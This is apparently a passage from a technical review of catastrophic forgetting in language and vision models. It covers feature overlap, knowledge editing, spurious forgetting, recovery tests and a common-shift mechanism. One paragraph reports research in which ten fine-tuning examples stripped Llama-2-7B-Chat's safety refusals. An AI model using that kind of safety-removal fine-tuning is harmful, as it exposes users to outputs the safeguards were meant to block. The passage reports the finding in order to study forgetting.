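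The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. If the classifier has no fixed offsets, uniform fading shouldn't hurt it much, because halving both class scores leaves the larger one larger. The fading must have been uneven, or left the features too weak relative to everything else in the layer. The rebuilt classifier could also have failed because the crosscoder, with only 192 features, missed information that the original classifier used. Training a new classifier on the old images would have helped separate these explanations. Crosscoders can also produce misleading differences between models, partly because their training penalises long vectors.

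Features in earlier layers gained capacity as the model learned new tasks, although previous studies had found early layers to be stable. When all ten classes shared one output layer, vectors shrank less and overlap increased more. A language model's shared vocabulary resembles this set-up more closely, so fading may not dominate in language models.

Another vision study suggests that much of the apparent loss of features is reversible. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a ResNet-18 image classifier after one task, then applied it after the network had learned another. Many features no longer counted as active, but a large share of them returned when the researchers fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old. On ten successive tasks from a reduced version of ImageNet, more features disappeared as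 training went on, and the map became somewhat less effective.

This conflicts with the vision-transformer result less than it seems to. A linear map can lengthen a faded vector as well as turn back a rotated one. Filus and colleagues also count a feature as active only if its strength often exceeds its old average, so a feature that had only faded could be counted as deleted and then as recovered. Their result shows that the change was often close to linear, but not whether fading or rotation caused it.

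### Merged features in language models

Both of these networks are small image classifiers, and there seems to be no direct replication of the crosscoder experiment in a language model. In the closest work, *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) attributes capability degradation to overlap. It argues that fine-tuning on narrow data merges features that pre-training had kept apart.

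They argue that the angle between two features' vectors depends on how often the features occur together. If two independent features are each active 1% of the time, they are active together only 0.01% of the time. A model trained on such data mostly has to represent one without the other, and confusing them increases its loss, so it learns nearly perpendicular vectors. In a narrow set of fine-tuning data, the same two features may almost always occur together. Telling them apart then reduces the loss very little, and their vectors can merge. When general text later activates one feature alone, readouts of the other respond as well.

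Chen and colleagues connect this to the final prediction through the output embeddings. Token j scores higher than token k when (u_j − u_k)·h + b_j − b_k is positive, where h is the final vector, u is a token's output embedding and b is its fixed offset. For each pair of tokens, the points where this expression equals zero form a flat boundary in the space of final vectors. Interference from a merged feature can push h across a boundary and change which token the model outputs. A small change in the representation can do this if h was already close to the boundary.

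The paper turns the theory into a training loss that limits how far fine-tuning shifts the correct token's lead over each competitor. In tests on 14 tasks with Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, it reports that this loss preserved general abilities better than representative existing methods and also improved results on the new tasks, using about 1.3 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. These results are useful evidence for the method but only indirect evidence for merging, because protecting those leads should help whether features overlap, fade or lose their readouts. The theory's own loss also comes from toy autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct their features, while a language model is trained to predict the next token.

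### Superposition and repeated editing

Researchers can study overlap in language models more directly through knowledge editing, which changes a single fact, such as a person's native language, by computing a change to the weights instead of training on examples. Single edits often work, but the model deteriorates badly after dozens or hundreds of them. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, attribute this to overlap between the stored facts.

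The methods they analyse treat a feed-forward matrix W as a memory that maps a key k, the activity at the subject's name, to a value v. To store a new pair (k_e, v_e), the method picks the matrix that fits the new pair exactly and changes the stored values for other keys as little as possible overall. The value for an old key k_j then changes by

p(k_e, k_j) × (v_e − Wk_e), where p(k_e, k_j) = (k_e·M⁻¹k_j) / (k_e·M⁻¹k_e)

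The second factor is the correction, and p is the overlap. M is the matrix of average products between the components of the keys, and M⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that many keys share. Without that weighting, the two-fact memory has p = 0.6, and the formula gives its change of −0.96. Later edits add more terms of the same kind.

Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. In every layer of every model, some pairs of facts had a nonzero p. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a model family, the values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models. Larger models have more dimensions, which would produce this trend even if the keys were random.

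The most striking pairs have similar names. In the first layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, p is 1.00 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that made Mayakovsky a native speaker of French would do the same to Bukovsky. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest that the model stores closely related knowledge together.

There is probably a simpler explanation. Each key is recorded at the last token of the name, and "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" have the same ending, as do "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", another pair with a p of 1.00. In GPT-J the first feed-forward block runs alongside the first attention block, so its input at that position contains only the last token. Two names that end in the same token must then have identical keys. This is a real hazard for edits in that layer, but it comes from reading only the end of a name,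 so it is little evidence of how the model packs different facts into limited space.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, a widely used method of this type. The model became less confident in unrelated facts and eventually got them wrong. The formula implies some interference whenever p isn't zero, but the experiment doesn't show that the facts with the largest overlaps disappeared first. Hu and colleagues also expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but the values of p average about zero, so the effects of many unrelated edits should partly cancel and the total should grow more slowly. Superposition is a plausible cause of editing failures, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the fundamental one.

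### When overlap is harmful and when it helps

More overlap doesn't always mean more forgetting. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial tasks with known features, mixing old examples into the training on each new task. For each feature, they tracked the length of its vector, R, and its overlap, S, the sum of the other vectors' squared projections onto its direction. Rarer features overlapped more. The vectors that shrank fastest had a small R and a large S, but long vectors were fairly stable even at high overlap.

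Allocated capacity combines these two measures, since its formula simplifies to C = R² / (R² + S). So the vulnerable features in this study had the lowest capacity. Shortening a feature's vector lowers its capacity further, so fading might make a feature more vulnerable to further fading, although Wasilewski and colleagues don't test this. Their tasks also never share features, and their measure of retention is vector length, not whether the network still gives correct answers.

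Overlap can improve a model's accuracy if the features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. The vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, and when both words were present, the activity from "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". The contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out, so a passage that named every month didn't produce a false "Christmas". In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the model reconstructed that word better alongside the passage's other words than on its own.

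This overlap helps because it lets the model use smaller weights. These autoencoders read each feature along its own vector. If two features always occur together and their vectors have a cosine of 0.6, each adds to the other's readout, so vectors of length 0.79 are enough to return the correct value of 1. Without that contribution, the vectors would need a length of 1. This explains why Prieto and colleagues found more of this arrangement in models trained with weight decay and in models with few dimensions. Any overlap lowers a feature's capacity, so helpful overlap would look like damage on that measure.

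The saving depends on the features occurring together. If one appears alone, its readout is only 0.625, and the absent feature's readout is 0.375. The autoencoders learned to suppress false signals like the second one with a negative offset followed by a cut-off at zero. The example fits the theory that fine-tuning merges features, although Prieto and colleagues didn't study forgetting. Overlap that a model learns from narrow data can be efficient for that data but cause errors on general text, where the features often appear apart.

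## Telling lost access from lost knowledge

A fine-tuned model that gets an old question wrong may have lost the answer itself or only its access to the answer. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, treat these as two separate factors in a prediction. With a finite list of possible tasks, their model becomes

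P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and θ is the task that the model's activity represents, such as "give the opposite of this word". The sum runs over the tasks. Suppose only the right task leads to the right answer. A model that activates the right task 30% of the time, and then answers correctly 90% of the time, scores 27%. A model that activates the right task 90% of the time, and then answers correctly 30% of the time, also scores 27%, but its main problem is carrying out the task rather than activating it.

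Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes, because a slight shift is enough to change the model's answer when two candidates are nearly tied.

Researchers distinguish lost access from lost knowledge by trying to recover the old answer another way. If they succeed, the information survived, unless the recovery procedure supplied it. Failure is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different method might have worked.

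### Asking the question differently

The easiest test is to change only the prompt. In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote each test question in two forms. In the plain form, the model continues a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it has to pick "Tokyo" from a numbered list and answer with the number. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in a row and tested it on four sets of general questions. Average accuracy fell by 10.24 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.93 points in the plain form. The model had evidently kept most of the underlying knowledge but lost some of its ability to follow the instruction.

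A correct answer to a reworded question shows that the weights still make that answer likely, unless the new wording hints at it. In this experiment, the model only had to rank candidate answers, and a model can often reject implausible candidates without knowing the right one. The average score can also stay stable when the model loses some facts but gains as many others. And if researchers try many prompts and keep the best, some of the apparent recovery will be due to chance.

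The same experiment shows why a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Worked examples normally help a model recognise a task, and they slightly helped the original Llama model. After fine-tuning, adding them to the prompt lowered accuracy by a further 14.67 points on average.

These results fit an earlier hypothesis, called task inference, that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). Under this hypothesis, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for, and forgetting can result from conflicts between tasks during that inference. Jiang and colleagues present their work as extending this idea to the model's internal activity.

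### Restoring old activity

If fine-tuning mainly disrupts the choice of task, restoring the old task signal should recover old answers. Jiang's group tests this in both papers with a vector that represents a task, called an instruction vector in the 2024 paper and a function vector in the 2025 paper. To build one, they run the model on prompts that contain solved examples and average each attention head's output at the last position. They then insert each average into a run whose examples have shuffled labels and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The vector is the sum of the averages for the ten heads with the largest effects.

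In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one comparison, adding the original model's vector to one layer of a fine-tuned model raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them.

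An important strength of this test is that every question in a task gets the same vector, so the vector can't contain the answers to particular questions. A test that copied the old model's activity on each question would be much less convincing, because that activity might already encode the answer.

The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The researchers tried adding the vector at five layers and reported the best result, which biases the estimate of recovery upward. The 2024 paper also reports that instruction vectors improved the *original* model on some tasks, before it had forgotten anything, so only the gain beyond what the same vector gives the original model should count as recovery. On a multiple-choice test, the vector might also raise the score just by making the model more likely to answer in the expected format.

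A second kind of evidence comes from training that holds the task signal in place. The 2025 paper adds one penalty on changes in the selected heads' activity and a second that pulls the model's predictions toward those of the previous model with the vector added. Llama-2-7B-Chat originally scored 54.43 on general tasks with worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on a sequence of classification tasks, it scored 27.71 without the penalties and 53.24 with both. This supports a link between the task signal and forgetting, but the second penalty also keeps the whole output close to an older model's, which would reduce forgetting under almost any theory of what causes it.

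### Training a new classifier on the old activity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activity without changing the network. If the network fails on an old task but a probe succeeds, the activity still distinguishes the old classes. *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and a drop in the probe's accuracy deep forgetting.

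The experiments trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and varied how many old images the network replayed. A small store of old images prevented most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting required a much larger store, and the gap between the two kinds of forgetting closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. The gap was widest when all tasks shared one output layer, as they do in a language model.

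One explanation for the gap is that, late in training, the activity for training images of the same class concentrates around one point. Researchers call this neural collapse. With only a few stored images of an old class, many different decision boundaries fit those images perfectly, and most of these boundaries cut through the rest of the class. A probe trained on plenty of old images can find a better boundary in the same activity.

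The features don't always stay, despite the paper's title. In a harder version of the experiment, the network's activity had to pass through a layer of ten dimensions, and training replayed 5% of the old images. With one output layer for all classes, accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points for the network and 26 points for the probe. When later tasks reused the same labels for new kinds of images, the drops were 46 and 35 points, respectively.

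Lanzillotta and colleagues also analyse what happens to old information without replay. Soon after training switches to a new task, the average activity for an old class loses almost all of its component in the directions that separate the current classes. In their theory, the rest lies in directions that the new gradients no longer affect. Only weight decay then shrinks it, multiplying it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With the settings for one of their networks, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, about 37% would remain after 100,000 steps.

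The theory assumes that forgotten classes behave like classes the network has never seen, and measurements in those directions support this. This makes a probe's success harder to interpret, because a good general-purpose network may separate classes it has never trained on, and the probe itself learns from labelled examples of the old classes. The networks with almost no deep forgetting were the pretrained ones, which may have separated the old classes before learning the old task. A better measure of memory is how much a probe's accuracy exceeds that of a probe trained the same way on a network that never learned the task. Even then, the network may not use the information that the probe finds.

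### Retraining on different old facts

Fast relearning, like that of Hetherington and Seidenberg's early networks, can be evidence that knowledge survived, but only if equally difficult new material takes longer to learn. If a model needs 20 steps to relearn ten old birthdays and also needs 20 steps to learn ten new ones, its relearning speed is not evidence that it retained the old ones.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) begin with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially refused every request in a set of harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, but refusing is also a general behaviour that ten examples might teach from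 scratch. To tell which happened, researchers would have to give the same ten refusals to a similar model without earlier safety training.

Their main experiment avoids the problem by testing facts that the retraining leaves out. They created 200,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A model that started from random weights then went through three stages:

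1. It read statements about 100,000 of the people for 80,000 steps.
2. It learned to answer questions about the same people for 62,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues call this Task 0.
3. It learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people, which is Task 1.

Task 0 teaches the model to use facts it already has, while Task 1 also requires it to learn new ones. The paper summarises the distinction as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment means the ability to apply stored knowledge to the task. A product, as in the formula at the start of this section, describes the idea better than a literal sum, because a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would score close to zero.

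Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different points, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 reached 96%.

This is strong evidence that the facts survived, since a model can't infer one set of arbitrary birthdays from another. The comparison slightly understates the recovery, because the drop to 10% counts an answer as correct if its first token is right, while the recovery score requires the complete answer. Retraining can also overwrite some of the remaining facts, so 96% is best read as a lower bound on what the model still stored. But half of Task 0 is a lot of training data, so the result doesn't show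 that a small amount of retraining would be enough.

### What the first 150 steps change

Zheng and colleagues also compared the weight changes from different stages of training. For each weight matrix, they measured the angle between the space of output directions changed in one stage and the space changed in another. The angle is near zero when the two spaces are almost the same and near 90 degrees when they are almost perpendicular.

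The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had. Later steps moved into a nearly perpendicular space, especially in the bottom layers, closest to the input. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo the alignment for Task 0. The angles between these spaces don't establish this, because two changes in the same space can reinforce or cancel each other. The test losses are better evidence, because they show that the two tasks' gradients initially point in opposite directions.

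The main direction of the model's activity shifted during the first 150 steps and again later, and the two shifts cancelled out over the whole of Task 1. Yet the old answers were still mostly inaccessible at the end, so this direction is a poor guide to whether a model can use an old fact.

To explain why perpendicular updates might preserve knowledge, the paper analyses a stack of linear layers, each computing X_new = (W + I)X. It assumes that the weights and updates are small and that WᵀΔW = 0. For a single layer that computes WX, the update then shifts the output at right angles to all the old outputs:

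(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = XᵀWᵀΔWX = 0

For the full stack, it proves that the shift has only a small component along the main direction of the old activity.

This theory adds little to the recovery experiment. If W is invertible, the assumption WᵀΔW = 0 allows no update. Small enough updates also produce a small shift along every direction, so the result for the full stack doesn't need the orthogonality assumption. The paper's bound on the total shift grows with the number of layers, which is a reason to train fewer layers, but not to freeze the bottom ones in particular. The case for freezing the bottom layers rests on the measured angles and the results of freezing them.

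### Freezing the bottom layers

Freezing means excluding some weights from training. The table compares it with other methods on the fictional biographies, after the model has learned Task 1.

| Method | Task 0 accuracy | Task 1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of old examples written by the model | 18.9% | 99.9% |
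| Subtracting part of the Task 1 update | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, with early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the real old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing also covered the input embeddings, and training stopped early once Task 1 accuracy passed 99%. Freezing preserved far more than any other method that used no old data. Still, the unprotected model recovered to 96% after retraining, so more than half of the stored facts remained inaccessible even with freezing. Gradient projection was meant to block the direction that undoes Task 0, but this direction varied between runs, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4.

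Subtracting part of the update partly restores the old weights. Restoring all of them would bring back the old answers but prove nothing about the new weights. Partial restoration is therefore informative only if the restored part is too small or too general to contain the missing facts. Here it recovered little, even though retraining had already shown that the facts were there.

The right number of frozen layers depends on what the model has to learn. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training, harmful requests succeeded 99.8% of the time without freezing, 79.6% with three frozen layers and 1.2% with six. The 1.2% rate doesn't measure how well the model learned the ten new examples, and a model that learned nothing would also stay safe. On TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks, freezing three layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the final average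 score from 47.4 to 53.2.

Freezing too many layers hurt performance when the tasks required new facts. In a fact-editing test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing one layer after the first task raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%. Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, showed the same pattern when it had to memorise new concepts.

### When recovery fails

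Longer fine-tuning may destroy knowledge as well as block access to it. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on instructions for ten epochs (complete passes through the data). They then tried to restore copies from different epochs by training them briefly on ordinary web text. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well. Afterwards, all the copies predicted other web text about as well as the original model.

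Copies from early in fine-tuning also regained or exceeded the original scores on MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Copies from late in fine-tuning improved but stayed clearly below them. Zhang and colleagues call the early stage pseudo forgetting and the late stage actual forgetting. MMLU scores all lie between roughly 41% and 47%, so the lasting loss on that test is at most a few points.

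Because the same treatment worked early and failed late, a change of text style can't fully explain the late loss. The late loss might still be a problem of access. Web text gives a model little practice at multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model's answers became steadily more confident during fine-tuning, which could lower accuracy even if the facts remained. A better check would be to retrain copies of the model from late in fine-tuning on some of the test questions and test them on others, as Zheng and colleagues did with the biographies.

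## How learning new facts shifts all old facts together

In the experiments described so far, researchers had to intervene to recover an old answer, by changing the prompt, adding a vector or retraining on old examples. Palit and colleagues found a case where a model recovered many old facts while training only on new ones. They argue that learning the new facts initially shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This shift hides the old facts, and further training partly reverses it.

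### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues mainly studied a small transformer with eight attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it on invented biographies, similar to those Zheng and colleagues used, for two groups of 2,000 people, A and B, until it recalled every fact. Each biography had six attributes, with between 127 and 221 possible answers for each. The researchers randomly split each attribute's answers into two halves, then drew group A's answers from one half and group B's from the other.

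They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people and no old ones. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B barely changed at first, but recall of A fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

Much of the loss was therefore spurious forgetting, since biographies of new people could not have retaught the model group A's arbitrary facts.

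Parts of this pattern were already known. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) found that fine-tuning small transformers on new people quickly corrupted what they had stored about old ones. Harvey and Stone (*Unicycling Helps Your French*, 1996) showed that training a network on unrelated associations usually improves its imperfect recall of old ones, which they attributed to the high dimension of weight space. Yang, Jones and colleagues (*Reawakening knowledge*, 2024) fine-tuned language models on documents in a fixed, repeating order and found that the models began to recover a forgotten document before training on it again. Palit and colleagues add a single mechanism for both the collapse and the recovery.

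### A memory whose keys share a direction

They explain the mechanism with a larger version of the two-fact memory. Each fact i has the key

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a unit vector that all facts share, and eᵢ is a random unit vector specific to one fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, μ corresponds to shared wording such as "The hometown of … is", and eᵢ corresponds to the person's name.

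Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is close to α. In the simulations, which use 128 dimensions and α = 0.5, it is typically within about 0.08 of 0.5.

The memory turns a key into a prediction in three steps:

h = W₁k

x = √d h / ‖h‖

p = softmax(W₂x)

The first matrix produces a hidden state h. Normalization then rescales h to a fixed length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The second matrix holds one output embedding for each of 32 possible answers, 16 in each half. The memory first learns 128 facts in A and 128 in B, then trains on 128 new facts whose answers all come from B's half.

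### Why every old fact moves the same way

Let δ_b be the error that arrives at the hidden state of new fact b. By the usual rule, ΔW = −η δxᵀ, this fact changes W₁ along its own key. Averaged over n new facts, one update moves the hidden state of an old fact a by

Δh_a = ΔW₁k_a = −(η/n) Σ_b (k_b·k_a) δ_b

Every overlap k_b·k_a is close to α, so this is approximately

Δh_a ≈ −ηα δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is. All the old hidden states therefore move by nearly the same vector, at a speed proportional to α. The approximation ignores small differences between the overlaps, but these vary in sign and mostly cancel across the new facts. In the simulations it stayed within 16% of the real update until the end of the collapse.

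The errors on the new facts add up in the average instead of cancelling, which makes the shift larger. The model's first guesses about the new people are spread over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in B's half, so every error includes a push from A's half toward B's. The model also starts out confidently wrong about the new facts, and normalization turns these errors into an extra push in the direction the new hidden states share.

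The size of this extra push probably explains why there was no collapse when the new answers came from both halves, even though the old states still moved together almost as far as before. A common shift is harmful only if it favours the wrong answers, and this one pushed group A's scores toward the new answers' half only a tenth as strongly.

### Why the shift hides some facts and spares others

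If we ignore normalization, moving every hidden state by the same vector changes each answer's score by the same amount for every old fact. Suppose that for a fact in A, the correct answer scores 5, another answer in A's half scores 2, and the best answer in B's half scores 1. If the shift lowers every score in A's half by 2 and raises every score in B's half by 3, the scores become 3, 0 and 4. The model now gives the wrong answer, but the correct one still leads the other answer in A's half by 3 points. The shift does little harm to a fact in B, because it raises the correct answer and the other answers in B's half by the same amount.

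The measurements fit this explanation. When recall of A's facts was lowest, the memory recalled 17% of them but ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 93%. The transformer recalled 12% and ranked the correct answer first within that half for 86%, even though each half contained more than 60 answers.

Normalization makes the collapse worse. If the common shift has length s and the part of a hidden state specific to one fact has length σ, normalization multiplies the specific part by √d/√(s² + σ²), which shrinks as s grows. When s equals σ, the specific part is 71% as long as it would be without the shift, and any two states with perpendicular specific parts have a cosine of 0.5. In the simulations, the average cosine between old states rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and their specific parts shrank by about a third.

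The output embeddings of A's answers changed by only about 5% during the collapse. The model soon stopped giving those answers any probability for the new people, which removed the gradient on those embeddings.

### Why normalization withdraws the shift

Whether the common shift grows or shrinks depends on whether it helps the model predict the new facts. Let u be the direction of the shift and v_b the direction of the specific part of new fact b. If s and σ are the same for all the new facts, the normalized state is

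x_b = √d (s u + σ v_b) / √(s² + σ²)

Now define two margins. The shared margin, γ_sh, is how much more u raises the correct answer's score than it raises the average score, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The individual margin, γ_ind, is the same quantity for v_b. Both are averages over the new facts. Increasing s adds more of u to the normalized state and leaves less of v_b. Differentiating with respect to s gives the net benefit to the correct answers, and the shift grows at α times that rate:

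ds/dt = α√d σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

At the start of fine-tuning, γ_sh is positive because u moves predictions into the right half of the answers, so the shift starts to grow from zero. The specific parts still point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the second term also increases s. While the shift is small, its growth speeds up because a larger shift outweighs more of the wrong guesses.

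Once the predictions have moved to the right half, γ_sh falls to almost zero, because a direction common to all the facts can't select the right answer for each one. What happens next depends on the individual margin, which becomes positive once the model has learned enough of the individual facts. From then on, the shift masks correct answers, so gradient descent reduces the shift. The old facts then reappear because their hidden states contain the same shift.

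This reversal takes time because the model learns individual facts slowly. The error on one new fact enters that fact's hidden state with a weight of only 1/n (1/128 in the simulations), while the average error enters every hidden state with a weight of α (1/2).

Without normalization, adding more of u no longer shrinks the specific part, and the equation becomes ds/dt = αγ_sh. The shift stops growing when γ_sh reaches zero, but the equation has no decay term to reduce it afterward.

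Palit and colleagues tested a version of the equation that lets s and σ differ between facts. It reproduced the measured shift to within 1% of its range when they supplied margins measured during the same training run. The test confirms how the shift depends on the margins, but the equation doesn't predict the margins.

Removing any one ingredient changes the course of forgetting:

| Change to the memory | Recall of A during fine-tuning |
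|---|---|
| None | Collapses, partly recovers, then erodes |
| Less shared structure in the keys (smaller α) | The collapse weakens until only gradual forgetting remains |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual forgetting only |
| No normalization, or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) in its place | Collapses and never recovers |

### Why recovery is incomplete

The small differences between key overlaps cancel in the average but still move each old fact differently. These movements accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors, and no term in the equations reverses them. This is ordinary interference between similar keys. When the memory got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. The memory also gradually loses group B's facts, and removing the common shift hardly helps because training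 on the new facts retrains group B's answers.

Two experiments on the memory distinguish the collapse from the erosion. Deleting the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ raised recall of A from 17% to 100% when recall was lowest, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. When Palit and colleagues instead blocked that part at every training step, recall of the old facts never collapsed, but it still fell to 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts also reduced the collapse more than the erosion, raising the lowest recall of the other facts from 17% to 50% but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

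The common shift doesn't disappear completely either. The training pressure that reverses it weakens as the model learns the new facts, and the output layer learns its own bias toward the new answers, which nothing reverses. This bias has a small effect, since freezing the output layer raised the recovered recall only from 56% to 61%.

### Testing the mechanism in a transformer

In the biography transformer, Palit and colleagues split the change in each old fact's scores into a common part, which is the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute, and a remainder specific to that fact. When they subtracted the common part, recall no longer collapsed and stayed almost perfect apart from a slow decline. The subtraction is the same for every person, so it can't have supplied the missing answers.

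Keeping only the common shift also produced a collapse and a recovery, but the collapse was shallower than in the full model. There, the common shift brings many old facts close to being recalled incorrectly, and the fact-specific changes then cause the errors. The fact-specific changes contributed more to the collapse in a second transformer that included feed-forward blocks. In that model, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then gradually fell to 75%. Subtracting the common shift raised the low point to 99%, so the collapse still depended on it.

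The shift came mostly from what the attention heads write into the residual stream. Restoring their value and output weights removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the query and key weights, which determine which tokens the heads attend to, removed 11%. When the model also had feed-forward blocks, those blocks and the attention value and output weights each accounted for about half of the shift.

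The timing also fits the theory. The low point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that moment. With only 125 new people, however, the low point came when the model already recalled 89% of their facts. In the simpler memory, where the individual margin is easy to measure, the shift peaked in every condition when that margin turned positive.

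Higher learning rates also made the collapse deeper. In the transformer with feed-forward blocks, halving the learning rate left only a shallow collapse. The theory can't explain this because it treats training as a continuous process in which the learning rate affects only the speed.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a similar effect in four language models with about one billion parameters each. When they compared models at the same loss on the fine-tuning data, those trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their representations had rotated further from the originals. In the model they examined most closely, most of this difference arose early in fine-tuning. They didn't test how much of the lost ability was recoverable, but the biography experiments suggest that fine-tuning for long enough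 may recover some of it.

### Old facts in a pretrained language model

The biography data guarantee that the new answers lie in a separate region. Palit and colleagues also tested the idea on knowledge from ordinary text, using OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The old knowledge was 422 facts from CounterFact, a collection of facts about subjects such as headquarters and citizenship. The model recalled 87% of these 422 facts before fine-tuning.

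They fine-tuned the model on two kinds of new facts in separate runs. One kind described invented people, with real employers, cities, countries and languages assigned at random. The other gave the manufacturers of real products that the model didn't know. In both runs, no new answer began with the same token as an old one. The important difference is that an invented name reveals nothing about the person's employer, while the name of a car model suggests a carmaker.

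Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%. The documents always state the answer straight after the relation, which taught the model to give an answer rather than some other continuation. For every old fact that became correct in this period, the model had already ranked the right answer above the other possible answers.

Recall then fell in both runs. With invented people, it dropped to 28% when the model had learned almost none of the new facts, recovered as the model learned them, and later declined gradually. With 1,000 invented people instead of 250, recall fell further and stayed low longer. With real products, recall fell more slowly but never recovered, even after the model had learned every new fact.

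### Removing one direction of each update

Old facts in a pretrained model appear in many different sentences, so there is no obvious set of hidden states from which to calculate a common shift. Palit and colleagues therefore looked for the shift in the weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight change into pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction. In the simple memory, the common shift comes from a single piece whose input direction is μ. Early in fine-tuning, this piece should be the largest, called the top singular direction. When the memory's collapse was at its worst, the top piece's input direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with μ.

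They removed the top singular direction from the change in each of OLMo's 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, tested the edited model, then restored the weights and continued training. The removed part typically made up about 15% of the change's squared size. The table gives the results with 250 invented people and with real products.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts, after edit | New facts recalled | New facts, after edit |
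|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

As a control, removing a random piece of the same size from each matrix left recall of the old facts unchanged in all four cases. This control is weak because a random direction in a large space will hardly overlap with the activity the model uses. Removing the second-largest piece would have been a better comparison.

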